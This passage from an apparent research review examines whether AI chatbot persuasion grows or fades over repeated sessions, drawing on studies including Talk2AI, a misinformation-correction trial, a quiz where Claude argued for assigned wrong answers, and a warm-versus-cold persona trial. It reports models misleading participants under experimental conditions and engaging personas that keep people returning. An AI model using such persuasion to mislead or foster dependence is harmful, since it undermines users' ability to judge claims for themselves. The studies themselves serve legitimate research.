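Stable conviction could mean that repeated sessions had little effect, but it doesn't show how much the first session persuaded people, because participants gave their first rating after it. Someone whose conviction dropped from 90 to 60 during the first chat and stayed there would have the same ratings as someone who had been at 60 all along. Participants also wrote a new opening message every week, so some may have rated their conviction in that week's arguments instead of the ones they began with.

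People reported more opinion change than their conviction ratings would suggest, and many of their answers fell between 60 and 90. These answers can't be added up across weeks, because a person who reports a large change after every session might be changing their mind steadily, or might be repeating a change that faded during the week. The researchers treat the answers as a measure of how influenced people felt, not of lasting belief change.

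The same people tended to report being influenced across sessions. Measured features of the participants and conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and adding a separate average for each person raised this to 55%. People who trusted language models more reported more change, so self-selection would be a problem if participants could choose their number of sessions.

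The paper's title claims more than the design supports. *Talk2AI* had no control group, and the instructions Carrillo and colleagues describe did not specify which position the models should defend. One participant, for example, wrote that rising carbon dioxide was causing floods and droughts and that action could not wait. A model would be unlikely to argue against that view, so a high conviction rating afterwards would not be a sign of resistance.

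### The same chatbot on different issues

A campaign could also cover a new issue in each session. In the example where every session adds 10 points, four monthly sessions on four different issues would leave changes of 0.6, 1.6, 4 and 10 points. These add up to 16.2 points, the same total as four sessions on one issue.

If people began to resist the chatbot's arguments, more conversations would no longer lead to more persuasion. People who are tired of a topic may respond again when it changes, but those who have stopped trusting the chatbot may resist it on any topic.

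*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long study in which people saw new material at every session. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, the 67 participants who completed the study judged whether news headlines and images were real or fabricated. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine turns and judged it again. The model tried to correct wrong answers and reinforced right ones.

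The conversations raised accuracy in all three sessions. The last row of the table is a calculation from the published figures.

| Percentage points | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before the chats, compared with week 0 | – | +3.4 | −6.8 |
| Gain from the chats | 22.4 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Accuracy after the chats, compared with week 0 | – | −3.7 | −3.1 |

Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's persuasive effect may have grown over time, because the gain was largest in week 4. But participants also made more mistakes before the chats that week, so the chatbot had more to correct. After the chats, their accuracy on the items they had discussed was slightly lower than in week 0. The study had only 67 participants, so these small differences could easily be due to chance, and they aren't clear evidence that either persuasion or resistance grew.

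The benefit did not carry over to items participants had not discussed. At the end of each session, they judged new items without help, and their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the drop came from fabricated items.

The study had no control group without AI, and each session used different items, so the chatbot may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Tiredness may have contributed, since accuracy at the start of the sessions fell less, by an amount that could have been due to chance. Whatever the cause, correcting one false story did not make people better at spotting the next, so each new story would need its own conversation.

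### Resistance to a chatbot that is often wrong

The clearest evidence of growing resistance comes from a quiz that people took in one sitting. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten questions, each with two possible answers. On every question, a persuader argued in a short chat for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding.

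On the first question, people were about 13 points more likely to choose the answer Claude argued for than the one a human persuader argued for. Claude's success rate then fell by about 1 point per question, while the human rate barely changed. If the decline was steady, Claude's lead was about 4 points by the tenth question. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, also became less persuasive, by about 0.8 points per question.

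Boredom with the quiz is unlikely to explain the decline, because it should have affected human persuaders' success rates too. Claude's success rate fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, but by only 0.5 points when it argued for the right one, and the smaller drop could have been due to chance.

Liu and colleagues then looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After doing so, people went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the figures were 59.1% and 60.0%.

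People who know more of the answers will have this experience more often and are harder to mislead anyway. But that should have lowered the figure for human persuaders too, so participants probably did learn to discount Claude's arguments. It is less clear why they didn't do the same with people. The models used more repetitive phrasing and rhetoric, which may have made their tactics easier to recognize.

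In the month-long misinformation study, the chatbot almost always argued for the truth, and people did not become noticeably less willing to follow it. The two studies suggest that people's resistance depends more on whether they have caught the chatbot in an error than on how many conversations they have had with it. But the studies also differ in many other ways, including the time between conversations.

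People may have fewer chances to catch errors in a political conversation than in a quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). A chatbot that makes false claims about policy might therefore stay credible longer than one that gives wrong quiz answers.

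### Whether longer chats have longer-lasting effects

A longer chat could matter more than its immediate effect suggests if that effect fades more slowly than a short chat's. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts slower fading when the extra time leads people to think more carefully about the arguments. But no published follow-up appears to have compared how much of the effect remains after short and long chats with a persuasive chatbot.

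The 2026 follow-up allows a rough comparison between conversations with more and less information. The AI made many more claims than the human persuaders, and 14% of its effect remained, compared with 5% of theirs. This difference is not informative because the interval for the human persuaders' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, or from −15% to 26% of their initial effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the AI's effect might fade faster if its rapid messages discouraged careful thought, but found no sign of this.

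A better comparison would be between the unrestricted AI and the version slowed to human speed, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive at first. If both versions kept 14% of their effect, the gap after ten months would be 0.6 points. The interval for the AI's remaining effect was almost 3 points wide, so a follow-up of this size could hardly detect that gap, let alone show whether one effect had faded faster than the other.

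### Weeks of daily conversation

Trials with many more sessions measure how people respond to a chatbot, not whether it changes their views on an issue. The largest, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 British adults talk with a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool talked with the model once and returned a month later.

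The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship. The "dose" in the paper's title is the strength of this adjustment, not the number of sessions.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and those of the colder versions rose by 0.19.

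If a chatbot persuades people partly by being likable, a single session could overstate how persuasive a warm manner will be over a month. A cold chatbot might become more persuasive as people get used to it. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ reliably between the warm and cold versions, and this did not change over the month, so persuasion that relies on useful information might weaken less over time.

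People's sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points per week, with much of the increase in the final week, while their sense of being understood fell by 1.7. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people can want to keep using a chatbot even as they like it less. The number of sessions people choose to have may therefore be a poor guide to how they respond to each one.

These trials also show that researchers can keep people in a study for many sessions. In the four-week trial, 89% of participants finished. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial in which American adults had 12 sessions of personal advice, each 7 to 20 turns long, over three weeks. Of those assigned to a chatbot, 84% completed all 12. *Talk2AI*, by contrast, lost most of the people who registered.
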